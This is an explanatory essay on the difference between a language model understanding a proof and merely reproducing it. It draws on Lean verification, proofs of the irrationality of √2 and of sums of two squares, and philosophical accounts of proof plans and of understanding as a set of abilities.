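# What it would mean for a language model to understand a proof rather than mimic one

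## Proofs, language models and the question

Language models, which are programs that generate text, now produce new mathematics. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, mathematicians laughed at its attempts at their subject. By March 2026, the logician Avigad's *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) described systems that prove research-level theorems. Much longer machine-written proofs have followed, including the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis discussed in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computers have checked these proofs, but few or no people can follow them. It is much clearer whether such a proof is correct than whether the model that wrote it understands it.

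Philosophers of mathematics have long asked what a person who understands a proof has beyond the knowledge that its conclusion is true. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, face a related problem because a system can do well on every familiar case for reasons that will not hold on the next one. Both literatures are relevant to the question of what a language model would need, beyond producing a correct proof, to understand what it wrote.

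### Theorems and two kinds of proof

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved. Most theorems have hypotheses, the conditions under which the conclusion holds. In "if a whole number is odd, then its square is odd", the hypothesis is that the number is odd. A lemma is a smaller theorem used to prove a bigger one.

Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs informally, in ordinary mathematical prose meant to convince a trained reader. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out in *Thinking Machines* that such prose follows no fixed list of logical rules, and that even very rigorous examples leave out a great deal of logical detail, which the reader has to supply. A formal proof is written in a logical language and derives every step from the axioms (the starting assumptions) by explicit rules, so the reader has no gaps to fill. Hales (2026) remarks in *What mathematicians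 should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that one could in theory check such a proof by hand, but the number of steps makes it work for a computer. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from the rules.

Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise, and the formal proof is about 500,000 lines long.

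Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular checker among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite. People who work in Lean usually type commands called tactics instead of spelling out the elementary rules one by one. Each tactic stands for a larger move, such as splitting an argument into two cases. Lean applies the move, checks it and displays the remaining goals. The proof is finished when there are none left.

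### What a checker's verdict establishes

Trusting Lean means trusting a small component called the kernel, which must check every proof. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, a theorem the kernel accepts follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean has three standard axioms. An author can leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry", and Lean will still mark later theorems that depend on the gap as proved, but a command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals the gap.

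The kernel is software and can have bugs. In 2026 AI systems became very good at finding them, and in August Lean's developers published two accounts of such bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that they responded by supplying several additional kernels, one of which comes with a formal proof that it accepts nothing inconsistent, assuming set theory is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others too. Rechecking a proof this way leaves very little doubt about its steps.

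The statement needs a separate check, because a flawless proof can prove the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A careless author might write this in Lean with a, b and c ranging over the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still compile the statement, because it is well formed, and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

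A statement that is true but weaker than the one advertised is worse for the reader, because it can still be proved. Xena reports that of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Spotting such a mismatch requires someone or something that knows what both versions mean, and for some theorems the definitions alone run to thousands of lines.

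The checker's verdict also doesn't show how the proof was produced or what anyone understood while producing it. People can get a proof past a checker without understanding much of it. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team used Lean to verify a difficult proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it.

### How a language model comes to write proofs

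A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters on an enormous body of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, they try to maximize the sum of log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) over all the text. The text includes textbooks and papers, so the model picks up the vocabulary and typical patterns of mathematical prose.

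The pretraining objective contains no term for truth or validity. Asperti and colleagues hold that pretraining is meant to teach a model to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human texts, not to reason. That is a fair description of the objective, but it does not settle what the training produces, because a model could predict the next line of a proof either by having seen the proof before or by working out what follows.

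Developers may then fine-tune the model on theorem statements paired with correct Lean proofs, so that it learns to predict the proof from the statement. This is still training by imitation, though the examples are better.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempt, an outside process scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more probable. For most mathematical questions, the score can come from comparing the attempt with a known answer. For formal proofs, it can come from the checker, without any human marking. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, using Lean to check the proofs, with one model generating problems while another learned to solve them. A system trained like this can find proofs that no human wrote, so it is not limited to copying. But a reward given at the end of an attempt depends only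 on the attempt, so a proof reached by a lucky guess earns the same reward as one reached through insight.

Around 2022 researchers also found that models solve many more mathematical problems if they first write out intermediate steps. Just adding the instruction "let's think step by step" helped. The model computes each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so the text works somewhat like scratch paper. Later models write out long reasoning of this kind by default. Developers can also use more computation on a single problem, for example by generating thousands of attempts and keeping one that a checker accepts. If the checker is reliable, this sometimes yields a correct proof even when most of the model's attempts are wrong.

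The largest projects combine all this in teams of agents. An agent here is a model that repeatedly writes Lean code, runs the checker and uses the error messages to try again. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes a September 2026 project in which dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The theorem already had a proof, which the agents put into a form that a computer could check.

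### The square root of 2, proved twice

Proofs of that size are too large to use as examples, but a much smaller theorem will do. The square root of 2 is irrational, which means that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Wiedijk's *The Seventeen Provers of the World* collects computer-checked proofs of this theorem from seventeen systems. Wiedijk writes that this proof and the proof that there are infinitely many primes are the two always used to show outsiders what a proof is. He chose the square root because it involves the real numbers, which take a lot of work to formalise, and he wanted to see which systems had done that work.

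The best-known proof, which appears in lecture notes from ETSU in much this form, goes as follows.

1. Suppose that √2 = a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers and the fraction is in lowest terms, so that no number above 1 divides both.
2. Multiply by b and square both sides. Then a² = 2b², so 2 divides a².
3. Therefore 2 divides a. This step is a small lemma: if a were odd, say a = 2k + 1, then a² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 would be odd as well.
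4. Write a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², and so 2c² = b².
5. So 2 divides b², and by the same lemma 2 divides b.
6. Now 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts the choice of a fraction in lowest terms. No such fraction exists.

In *irrational roots*, Avigad (2015) gives a formal version, written for an early release of Lean, that follows almost the same argument. It assumes that a and b have no common factor and concludes that a² ≠ 2b². Each line cites the lemma that justifies it, including one for the step from "a² is even" to "a is even". The statement doesn't contain the symbol √2, so the reader has to recognize that this fact about whole numbers amounts to the irrationality of √2.

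The second proof counts factors of 2. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. Let v(n) be the number of 2s in that product for n. For example, v(12) = 2 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their counts, so v(a²) = 2v(a), which is even, and v(2b²) = 1 + 2v(b), which is odd. Therefore a² and 2b² can't be equal. Math Lair's *The Square Root of 2* explains this in terms of pairs. The primes in a square pair off, but in 2b² one 2 is left over.

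The first proof needs the fraction to be in lowest terms, while the second works for any fraction but needs the fact that prime factorisations are unique. The proofs also generalise differently. Arthan was surprised that the people building proof assistants seemed to know only one proof, and in *¬√2 ∈ Q* (2005) had a computer check three. Arthan notes that the familiar argument about even numbers extends to the square root of any prime. Another argument from divisibility covers the square root of every whole number that is not a perfect square.

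### Two models that print the same proof

Suppose someone asks two language models to prove that √2 is irrational, and both print exactly the six steps above. The proof appeared many times in the first model's training data, and the model reproduces it from memory. The second model has no stored copy. It derives the equation a² = 2b², searches for a property that the two sides cannot share, tries divisibility by 2, and follows the consequences until they contradict the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms.

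Testing the proof for correctness cannot distinguish these two models, because both produced the same text. A more demanding reader, a proof checker run on a formal version, or a grader of clarity or elegance would also give both the same result. If one model understands the proof and the other mimics it, meaning that it produces the text by a process that does not depend on what makes the proof work, then the models differ in the processes that produced the text and in what else those processes would produce.

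That difference starts to matter with the next problem. Take √12. A model that reuses the remembered text with 12 in place of 2 will write that 12 divides a², so 12 divides a. This is false: 12 divides 36, which is 6², but it does not divide 6. The conclusion happens to be true all the same, since √12 is irrational, so a user who looks only at the conclusion will notice nothing. A model with a hold on why the original argument works would see that the lemma in step 3 needs a prime, and would switch from 12 to 3. (In the counting proof the change is just as small. Counting 2s no longer gives a contradiction, because 12 contains two of them, but counting 3s does.)

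If the proof about √12 were formal, a checker would catch the bad step, and someone who wants only certified theorems may reasonably not care which model produced them. But people also rely on models where no checker applies, such as for informal arguments, for judging whether a Lean statement matches the theorem in a paper, and for advice on which approach to try. A checker also works only after the attempt, so it can't predict which other problems a model will solve. The reciting model's proof about √2 is evidence about √2 and little else, while the other model's proof is evidence about a whole range of problems, many of which nobody has posed yet. Even a model that isn't reciting may have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases by tracking something that merely accompanies the right answer in those cases.

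A real model may not fit either description. It could recall the outline of a proof and work out the details, as many students do in examinations, or it could derive one lemma and reproduce the next from memory.

Criteria for telling these cases apart are either behavioural, based only on what the model outputs on this problem and others, or mechanistic, based on the computation that produced the output. This division is older than language models. Avigad notes that cognitive scientists distinguish accounts of the mind that describe abilities through behaviour from accounts that look for the mental representations behind the behaviour. Avigad's own proposal for mathematical understanding is closer to the second kind, but it holds that one cannot separate representations from the processes that act on them.

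## Checking the steps of a proof and seeing its plan

A reader can check every step of a proof, find nothing wrong, and still not know why the steps come in the order they do. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, begin with this observation, taken from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In 1908 Poincaré wrote that some readers are content once they see that each step obeys the rules, but most also want to know the reason for the order of the steps. If the steps seem "engendered by caprice", these readers do not feel they have understood the proof. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who published under a single name, likewise wrote in 1950 that a reader who has only checked the deductions one by one, without looking for the ideas that led to this chain of deductions, has not really understood the proof.

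A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a proof is valid, which Poincaré says is enough for some readers to feel they understand it. Others also want to know why the steps come in that order. If Poincaré is right that this is part of understanding, a system could be as reliable as Lean on every step of a proof and understand none of it.

### Two proofs about sums of squares

Avigad illustrates the difference with a fact that goes back to the Greek mathematician Diophantus, that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4².

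One proof uses only school algebra. Let x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², and multiply out:

xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

Now subtract 2abcd from the first two terms and add it to the last two. The total stays the same, and each pair of terms becomes a perfect square:

xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

For 65, take a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2. The formula gives (6 − 2)² + (4 + 3)² = 4² + 7². Taking d = −2 instead, which leaves d² unchanged, gives 8² + (−1)².

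Anyone who can expand brackets can check this. But the proof doesn't show why anyone would think of 2abcd, except that it works, and Avigad says the proof leaves the result mysterious.

The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers (possibly negative) and i² = −1. The conjugate of α = a + bi is α′ = a − bi. The norm of α is the product of the two, N(α) = αα′ = a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Arithmetic treats i and −i alike, and therefore the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. It follows that

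N(αβ) = (αβ)(α′β′) = (αα′)(ββ′) = N(α)N(β).

So if x and y are norms, xy is too, which completes the proof. For 65, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, whose norm is 4² + 7². Replacing 3 + 2i by its conjugate gives (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, whose norm is 8² + 1², so the two ways of writing 65 come from the choice of sign in 3 ± 2i.

The Gaussian integers also make the algebraic proof clearer. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, so the two expressions that the trick with 2abcd produced are the real and imaginary parts of an ordinary product. Avigad reports that the second proof gives even experts a warm feeling of insight. A checker would accept both proofs, so anything the second one adds is separate from correctness.

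### A proof that is easy to check

A more extreme case is Zagier's (1990) *A One-Sentence Proof*, which proves in a single sentence that every prime of the form 4k + 1, such as 5, 13, 17 or 29, is a sum of two squares. The proof uses involutions, which are maps that return every element to itself when applied twice. An involution on a finite set pairs up the elements it moves and leaves the rest, its fixed points, where they are, so the size of the set and the number of fixed points are both odd or both even.

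Let p = 4k + 1 be a prime, and let S be the set of all triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = p. Zagier's involution sends (x, y, z) to

- (x + 2z, z, y − x − z) if x < y − z,
- (2y − x, y, x − y + z) if y − z < x < 2y,
- (x − 2y, x − y + z, y) if x > 2y.

The borderline cases never happen, because x = y − z would make p a perfect square and x = 2y would make it divisible by 4. The first and last rules always change x, so a fixed point can come only from the middle rule, which leaves a point fixed only when x = y. Then p = x(x + 4z). Since p is prime, x = 1 and z = k. The map has exactly one fixed point, (1, 1, k), so S has an odd number of elements.

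A much simpler involution on S swaps y and z. Because S has an odd number of elements, this map also has a fixed point, a triple with y = z. For that triple, p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares.

When p = 13, k is 3 and S contains three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier's map leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged and exchanges the other two. The swap exchanges (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 1) and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged. That last triple gives 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

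Zagier calls the checks immediate and leaves them to the reader, who needs only algebra and some patience. Yet the blog post *happy st patricks day and sum of squares* (2009) describes a common reaction: the proof clearly works when you read it carefully, but "if you look away it seems magical".

Working backwards makes some of the proof less mysterious. The aim is to write p as x² + (2y)². If we loosen this to x² + 4yz, we need a triple with y = z, which is a fixed point of the swap. The swap must have a fixed point if S has an odd number of elements, and one way to show that S does is to find another involution with exactly one fixed point. This reasoning doesn't explain the choice of the three-line map. Zagier obtained the map by simplifying a proof by Heath-Brown, who had drawn on Liouville, but his one-sentence proof doesn't include that history.

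The mathematician Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, offers a way to identify such moves. He considers it a clear case of pulling a rabbit out of a hat when someone fills in a variable with an expression that is not in any sense present in the problem as it stands. Zagier's map fits that description well.

### What a plan is

Hamami and Morris propose that a person understands a proof if and only if they have rationally reconstructed its plan. They take the idea of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studied how people with limited time and attention manage long activities. For example, someone might commit to spending a week in New York before working out the details. Later they decide to fly, then choose a flight, then a way of getting to the airport. Each decision turns one intention into several more specific ones, and Bratman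 calls the reasoning behind these decisions practical reasoning. A plan is the whole structure of intentions, with the specific ones nested inside the general ones.

Hamami and Morris (2019), in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, apply this to mathematics. They treat a written proof as a report of inferences that somebody carried out. Every intention behind those inferences has the same form: to show a conclusion C from hypotheses P₁, …, Pₙ. If a single inference will do, the person makes it. Otherwise they have to split the intention into smaller ones. The plan is then a tree with the theorem at the root, in which practical reasoning produces each group of branches from the intention above it. The plan of the familiar proof about √2 looks roughly like this:

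- Show that √2 is irrational.
  - Suppose that √2 = a/b in lowest terms, and show that a contradiction follows.
    - Show that 2 divides a. (Get a² = 2b², so 2 divides a², and apply the lemma.)
    - Show that 2 divides b. (Write a = 2c, get b² = 2c², and apply the lemma again.)
    - Infer that the fraction was not in lowest terms after all.
  - Infer that no such fraction exists.

The lemma about even squares has a small tree of its own.

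Rational reconstruction has two parts. In the tracking part, the reader recovers the tree from the text. In the rationality part, the reader uses their own practical reasoning to work out the decision behind each split. A reader can recover the tree without being able to work out these decisions.

Most of the decisions in the proof that √2 is irrational are easy to recover. The proof is by contradiction because the theorem is that no fraction equals √2, and the usual way to prove that something doesn't exist is to assume it does and derive a contradiction. The proof uses divisibility by 2 because 2 appears as a factor in the equation a² = 2b².

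The choice of lowest terms is harder, since it appears in the first line but isn't used until the last. A reader can rediscover it by trying the proof without it. If the proof starts from an arbitrary fraction a/b, the same steps show that a and b are both even. This isn't a contradiction, since fractions such as 6/4 also have an even top and bottom. But one can cancel the 2 and run the argument again on the smaller fraction. This would repeat forever, which is impossible because positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller. Choosing lowest terms at the start replaces this repetition with one line, so the first step of the written proof may well have been among the last things its inventor settled. Hamami and Morris compare this to planning a trip, where people often choose the bus to the airport near the end even though it is one of the first things they take.

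The proof that counts factors of 2 has a different tree that doesn't use lowest terms, and someone could understand either proof without understanding the other. Understanding also comes in degrees. Hamami and Morris measure it by the share of the plan a reader has reconstructed, and suggest giving more weight to the harder decisions. A student who follows everything except the choice of lowest terms has understood most of the proof and can say exactly what is missing.

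Often several methods could apply to the same intention, so it is important to be able to pick the promising one. Hamami and Morris call this ability resolution expertise, but they do not try to explain how it works, because that would lead into the whole question of how people discover proofs.

### What the account explains

On this view, a step seems capricious when the reader cannot connect it to the theorem by an unbroken chain of decisions. Bourbaki's "ideas" are subplans. What mathematicians call the architecture of a proof is its main branches and how they join, and the details they advise skipping are the inferences low in the tree. The account is also compatible with Avigad's view of understanding as a set of abilities, since reconstructing a plan takes abilities.

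All this fits the account, but Hamami and Morris designed it around such remarks, so the fit is only modest evidence for it. A better test would be to take a proof that puzzles people, use the account to identify what they are missing, and see whether supplying it helps.

They try this on a short proof about groups that James McKay published in 1959. A group is a set with a multiplication, an element 1 that changes nothing, and for each element an inverse that multiplies with it to give 1. The theorem is that if a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1, counts these lists in two ways, and compares the results. The steps are easy to verify, but a reader may have no idea why anyone would think of these lists. Such a reader can see that the plan splits the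 theorem into two counts, but can't reproduce the decision to split it that way.

McKay's introduction contains the missing reasoning for the case p = 2. Each row of the group's multiplication table contains exactly one 1, so the table has as many 1s as rows. The 1s off the diagonal come in mirror-image pairs, because ab = 1 implies ba = 1. If the number of rows is even, the number of 1s on the diagonal must therefore also be even, and those 1s correspond to the solutions of x² = 1. Lists of p elements extend the same idea to larger primes. The lists no longer look arbitrary to readers who have seen this, although the proof is just as correct without it. The example fits what Hamami and Morris's account predicts, but it is only one example, and they picked it.

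### Motivated proofs

The mathematician George Pólya complained in 1949 about a proof of his own. It establishes Carleman's inequality: if a₁, a₂, … are non-negative numbers, not all zero, then the sum of all the terms (a₁a₂…aₙ)^(1/n) is less than e times the sum of all the aₙ, where e is about 2.718. The proof begins by defining numbers c₁, c₂, … such that c₁c₂…cₙ = (n + 1)ⁿ, and it reaches the result a few correct lines later. Pólya imagined a reader objecting that the c's appear like "a rabbit pulled out of a hat".

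Hamami and Morris retell how Pólya found the c's. The obvious tool is the inequality that puts the nth root of a product of n numbers at or below their average. Applying it directly to the a's gives only an infinite bound, because the inequality is tightest when the numbers are nearly equal, and the a's may be very unequal. So Pólya multiplied them by adjustable numbers, the c's, to even them out, and ran the argument again without deciding what the c's were. He then chose the formula with (n + 1)ⁿ because it simplified an awkward sum.

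*Rationality in Mathematical Proofs* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) explains what is wrong with leaving this out by appealing to one of Bratman's norms for planning, that planners should believe their plan could succeed. A reader who has just met the c's has no reason to believe that a plan with this beginning will lead anywhere, except that the step comes from a successful proof. Hamami and Morris argue that this is the wrong kind of reason, since otherwise Pólya's reader would have nothing to complain about. Their argument applies to machine proofs, because a certificate from Lean gives a reader only that kind of reason for each step.

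Morris (2015), in *Motivated Proofs*, attributes to Pólya the view that readers want to see that the steps are correct and how they advance the argument. Morris adds that readers also want to see where the steps come from, and argues that proofs which show this make their ideas easier to reuse. In Zagier's proof, for example, a reader can see on a second reading what the three-line map contributes, but still not how anyone came to think of it.

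Many published proofs are like this. *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026) describes much of the literature as full of definitions and lemmas that seem to come out of nowhere, which is a problem for students and for AI systems that train on it. Gowers's group is building a database of proofs that show where their ideas come from. A language model trained on ordinary papers is mostly exposed to the finished steps and seldom to the decisions behind them. The model could still work out those decisions, as human readers have to.

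### Tracking the state of a proof

Some AI researchers look for understanding in world models, which are internal representations that keep track of objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that having a world model does not amount to understanding, and mathematical proofs are one of their main cases.

1. A world model tracks states and the transitions between them.
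2. One can describe a proof in these terms. The state is what the proof has established so far, and the rules of logic govern the transitions.
3. A system with such a model can confirm that each transition is legitimate and trace the conclusion back to the premises. This is verification.
4. Understanding a proof takes more. One must also know why the steps come in this order, which of them is the key one, and why its constructions were natural choices.
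5. Tracking the logical states does not provide this further knowledge.
6. So a system can have a world model of a proof without understanding the proof.

Gupta and Pruthi's most vivid example is Zagier's proof. A system that tracked the proof's logical states could confirm that the map has exactly one fixed point, but could not identify this as the crucial insight or explain why anyone would consider the set S. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model is not enough to understand a proof. They allow that an AI model might understand one by other means, and they ran no experiments.

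A defender of world models would most naturally object to premise 5 by asking why the states should contain only logical facts. Gupta and Pruthi raise this objection themselves, partly through Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a machine built from dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. One particular domino never falls. We could use a record of the dominoes to explain this by the fact that its neighbours never fall either, but the illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime. The defender could add "641 is prime" to the states, and could likewise add goals and strategies to the states of a proof.

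They answer that nothing could then count against the theory, because the theory's defenders can add whatever understanding turns out to involve to the states afterwards. The claim becomes "world models can capture understanding if we put understanding into the states", which is circular.

This is a fair answer to someone who adds a new kind of state after every failure, but it is less convincing against someone who specifies in advance which states matter, as the tree of intentions proposal does. Goals are also an ordinary kind of state to include, since Lean displays the remaining ones after every move. The enriched claim could be refuted, because a researcher could look for a representation of the current goal inside a model and fail to find it.

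Tracking goals is still only part of reconstructing a proof. Two systems might hold the same tree of goals for the √2 proof, even though one copied it and the other worked out why the proof fails unless the fraction is in lowest terms. Adding goals to a world model's states therefore brings it closer to understanding, but leaves out the reasons for choosing those goals.

### Proofs without a plan, and plans the author never had

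Suppose a program strings inferences together at random until it prints the six-step proof about √2. Hamami and Morris consider a similar case, in which a mathematician and a computer searching at random find the same proof. They say we would credit the mathematician with a plan but be reluctant to credit the computer with one. They conclude that a plan belongs to whoever produced the proof, not to the text.

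That is a problem for their later account of understanding. A student could surely understand the randomly found proof, but it has no plan behind it to reconstruct. Hamami and Morris reply that the student proceeds as if a rational planner had written the proof, and in fact constructs a plan for the first time. A reviewer suggested that "grasping a viable plan" might be a better phrase, and they agree that it has advantages. It does seem better, because it makes understanding independent of how the proof was found.

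Large brute-force searches are harder to deal with. Avigad mentions satisfiability solvers, programs that determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. When none does, they can produce proofs that are terabytes long. Such a proof has a plan at the top, because people chose to turn a mathematical problem into a formula and have a program rule out every possibility. Lower down, there may be no reason for a particular step except that the search tried it and it worked. A reader who knows this has grasped nearly the whole plan if exhaustive search counts as one method, but almost none of it if every step in the file needs its own reason. The share of the plan a reader grasps therefore can't measure understanding until somebody decides how finely to divide the plan. In their 2023 paper, Hamami and Morris leave computer-generated proofs for a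 separate study, remarking only that traces of the programmers' rationality may survive in them.

In the opposite case, a reader finds a plan that the author never had. Some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs in number theory anticipate methods from group theory, which mathematicians developed later. A modern reader can describe a plan for these proofs in terms of group theory, which Euler and Gauss could not have done. Hamami and Morris accept this as understanding, and say that readers quite often come to understand a proof better than its author did. If we know that the author had something else in mind, we can say that the reader understands the proof, though not in the way the author intended.

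The plan account seems right for people. Oddly, it also implies that a language model could mimic a proof while writing it and come to understand it afterwards. For example, a model might recite the proof that √2 is irrational from memory, then work out from the text why the fraction has to be in lowest terms. A sensible plan that a model offers afterwards is therefore weak evidence about how the model found the proof.

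Hamami and Morris discuss language models only as sources of proofs that people then try to understand. Their example is a short proof by induction from NaturalProver, a 2022 system, and they presume that no planning went into it. That is harder to presume of current models, which may write out many attempts before settling on a proof.

A model could also have memorised the plan. Teachers have explained the proof that √2 is irrational many times, so its plan is probably in the training data along with its steps. This is a problem for benchmarks that ask models for the plan of a proof. Hamami and Morris's definition excludes a memorised plan, because it requires readers to reason their own way from each intention to the next. But a recited plan and a reasoned one can have the same wording. To tell them apart, one would have to ask for something the recited version doesn't contain, such as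 a proof of the same result that starts from an arbitrary fraction and never mentions lowest terms.

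## Understanding as a set of abilities

Asking readers to redo a proof in a new way tests what they can do with it. In *Understanding proofs* (2008), and again in his 2026 chapter, Avigad argues that understanding a proof consists in having such abilities, and that they are more than evidence of understanding.

Avigad's main evidence is the way people back up claims about understanding. If you say that a student understands complex analysis and somebody asks what you mean, you will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems they can state and apply correctly. People talk about the history of mathematics in the same way. Number theorists say that Riemann's work on the zeta function was an advance because it enabled Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin, in 1896, to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. Avigad contrasts understanding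 with knowledge, which at any moment is a fixed stock of definitions, theorems and proofs. Understanding enables someone to use that stock and add to it.

### What a reader can do with the √2 proof

The six-step proof that √2 is irrational illustrates several of the abilities on Avigad's 2008 list. A reader who understands the proof can justify its steps. If a sceptic questions the step from "a² is even" to "a is even", the reader can answer that odd numbers have odd squares, and write out the algebra if the sceptic doubts that too. The reader can also outline the argument in a sentence, by saying that a fraction equal to √2 would have an even numerator and denominator no matter how far it had been reduced. Finally, they can identify the lemma about even squares as the key point, since nearly everything else is substitution and rearranging.

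Motivating a step means explaining why one might have expected it. For example, the proof that √2 is irrational squares both sides early. This is an obvious step because all we know about √2 is that it is positive and its square is 2. Squaring also leaves an equation between whole numbers, which lets us reason about divisibility. Hamami and Morris would count this explanation as recovering part of the proof's plan.

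The reader can also find similar proofs. The proof for √3 uses divisibility by 3 instead of odd and even, and it needs the lemma that if 3 does not divide a number, it does not divide the number's square. This is true because such a number has the form 3k + 1 or 3k − 1, and its square is 3(3k² ± 2k) + 1. A less similar example is the proof that log₂3, the power to which one must raise 2 to get 3, is irrational. If it were a/b, with a and b positive whole numbers, then 2ᵃ would equal 3ᵇ, which is impossible because 2ᵃ is even and 3ᵇ is odd. This proof has no square roots and doesn't need lowest terms, but it still turns a supposed fraction into an equation between whole numbers and compares the factors of 2 on each side.

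In a 2026 chapter, Avigad states the last ability more strongly, as the ability to discover the proof and others like it. Taken literally, this would mean hardly anyone understands a difficult proof, since few of its readers could have found it. Elsewhere in the chapter, he asks only that the reader see a process by which someone could have discovered the proof.

### Being told why

The philosopher Alison Hills defends a similar view of understanding in general. Her *Understanding Why* (2016) is about what it takes to understand why something is so. Let p be a fact and q the reason for it, and let p′ and q′ be a similar but different fact and its reason. Someone who understands why p can, in suitable circumstances:

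1. follow another person's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in their own words
3. conclude that p from the information that q
4. conclude that p′ from the information that q′
5. give q as the explanation, when told that p
6. give q′ as the explanation, when told that p′

For Hills, someone with these abilities has the relationship between the fact and its reason "under your control".

Let p be the irrationality of √2, and let q be the reason given by the counting proof, that in a² = 2b² the left side has an even number of factors of 2 and the right side an odd number. Let p′ be the irrationality of the cube root of 2, for which the equation is a³ = 2b³. Someone who has memorised "even on one side, odd on the other" will get stuck, because both counts can now be odd. But the number of factors of 2 in a³ is a multiple of 3, and the number in 2b³ is one more than a multiple of 3, so the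 counts can't be equal. To see this, one has to recognise that "even" mattered in the original proof only because the exponent was 2.

Hills thinks testimony cannot supply understanding by itself because understanding requires the abilities that involve p′ and q′. Suppose a reliable friend tells you that √2 is irrational because of the mismatch in the number of 2s. If you believe your friend, you know that √2 is irrational and why, and you can probably repeat the explanation. But you have learned one reason for one fact, which may be no help with the cube root. Your friend could add a general rule about nth roots, which would cover the cube root but not log₂3, which isn't a root. However many rules your friend adds, you still have to recognise for yourself when one applies and how.

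Being told something can still produce understanding. A mathematician who has never seen the counting proof might need only the hint "count the 2s" to reconstruct the whole proof and extend it to other roots. She can do this because she already has most of the abilities needed to use the hint.

Some philosophers think Hills overemphasizes abilities. They hold that understanding why something is so is just knowing a correct explanation of it, and takes no abilities beyond those such knowledge requires. They still have to say what is missing when somebody has learned an explanation by rote, and philosophers widely agree that it is the ability to reason with the explanation. Both sides would probably ask a student much the same questions to test their understanding of a proof.

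Similar cases are also the most informative to give a language model, which has probably seen the √2 proof explained many times. But the cube root of 2 is in plenty of textbooks too, and whether a case is new depends on what the reader has seen.

### A test for students

Mathematics educators have turned a list of this kind into an actual test. Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, started from an earlier model of how school pupils read geometry proofs and extended it to university mathematics. Their model has seven kinds of question. Three are local, which means that they concern particular statements or steps, and four are holistic, concerning the proof as a whole. Here is how each kind might look for the six-step proof about √2:

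| Kind of question | Sample question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Local: meaning of terms and statements | Is 9/15 in lowest terms? | No, because 3 divides both numbers. |
| Local: logical status of statements and proof framework | Does the proof establish that √2 = a/b? | No. It assumes this in order to refute it. |
| Local: justification of claims | Why does 2 divide a if it divides a²? | The square of an odd number is odd. |
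| Holistic: summary through high-level ideas | What is the main idea, in one sentence? | A fraction equal to √2 could never be fully reduced. |
| Holistic: modular structure | How does the part about b depend on the part about a? | It needs a = 2c, and then uses the same lemma again. |
| Holistic: transfer to another context | Prove that the cube root of 2 is irrational. | a³ = 2b³ makes a even. With a = 2c, b³ = 4c³, so b is even too. |
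| Holistic: illustration with examples | Illustrate the lemma with a = 6 and a = 7. | 36 is even and so is 6; 7 is odd and so is 49. |

For this proof, the last kind of question has to be about the lemma. No fraction equals √2, so no example can illustrate the assumption that the proof starts from.

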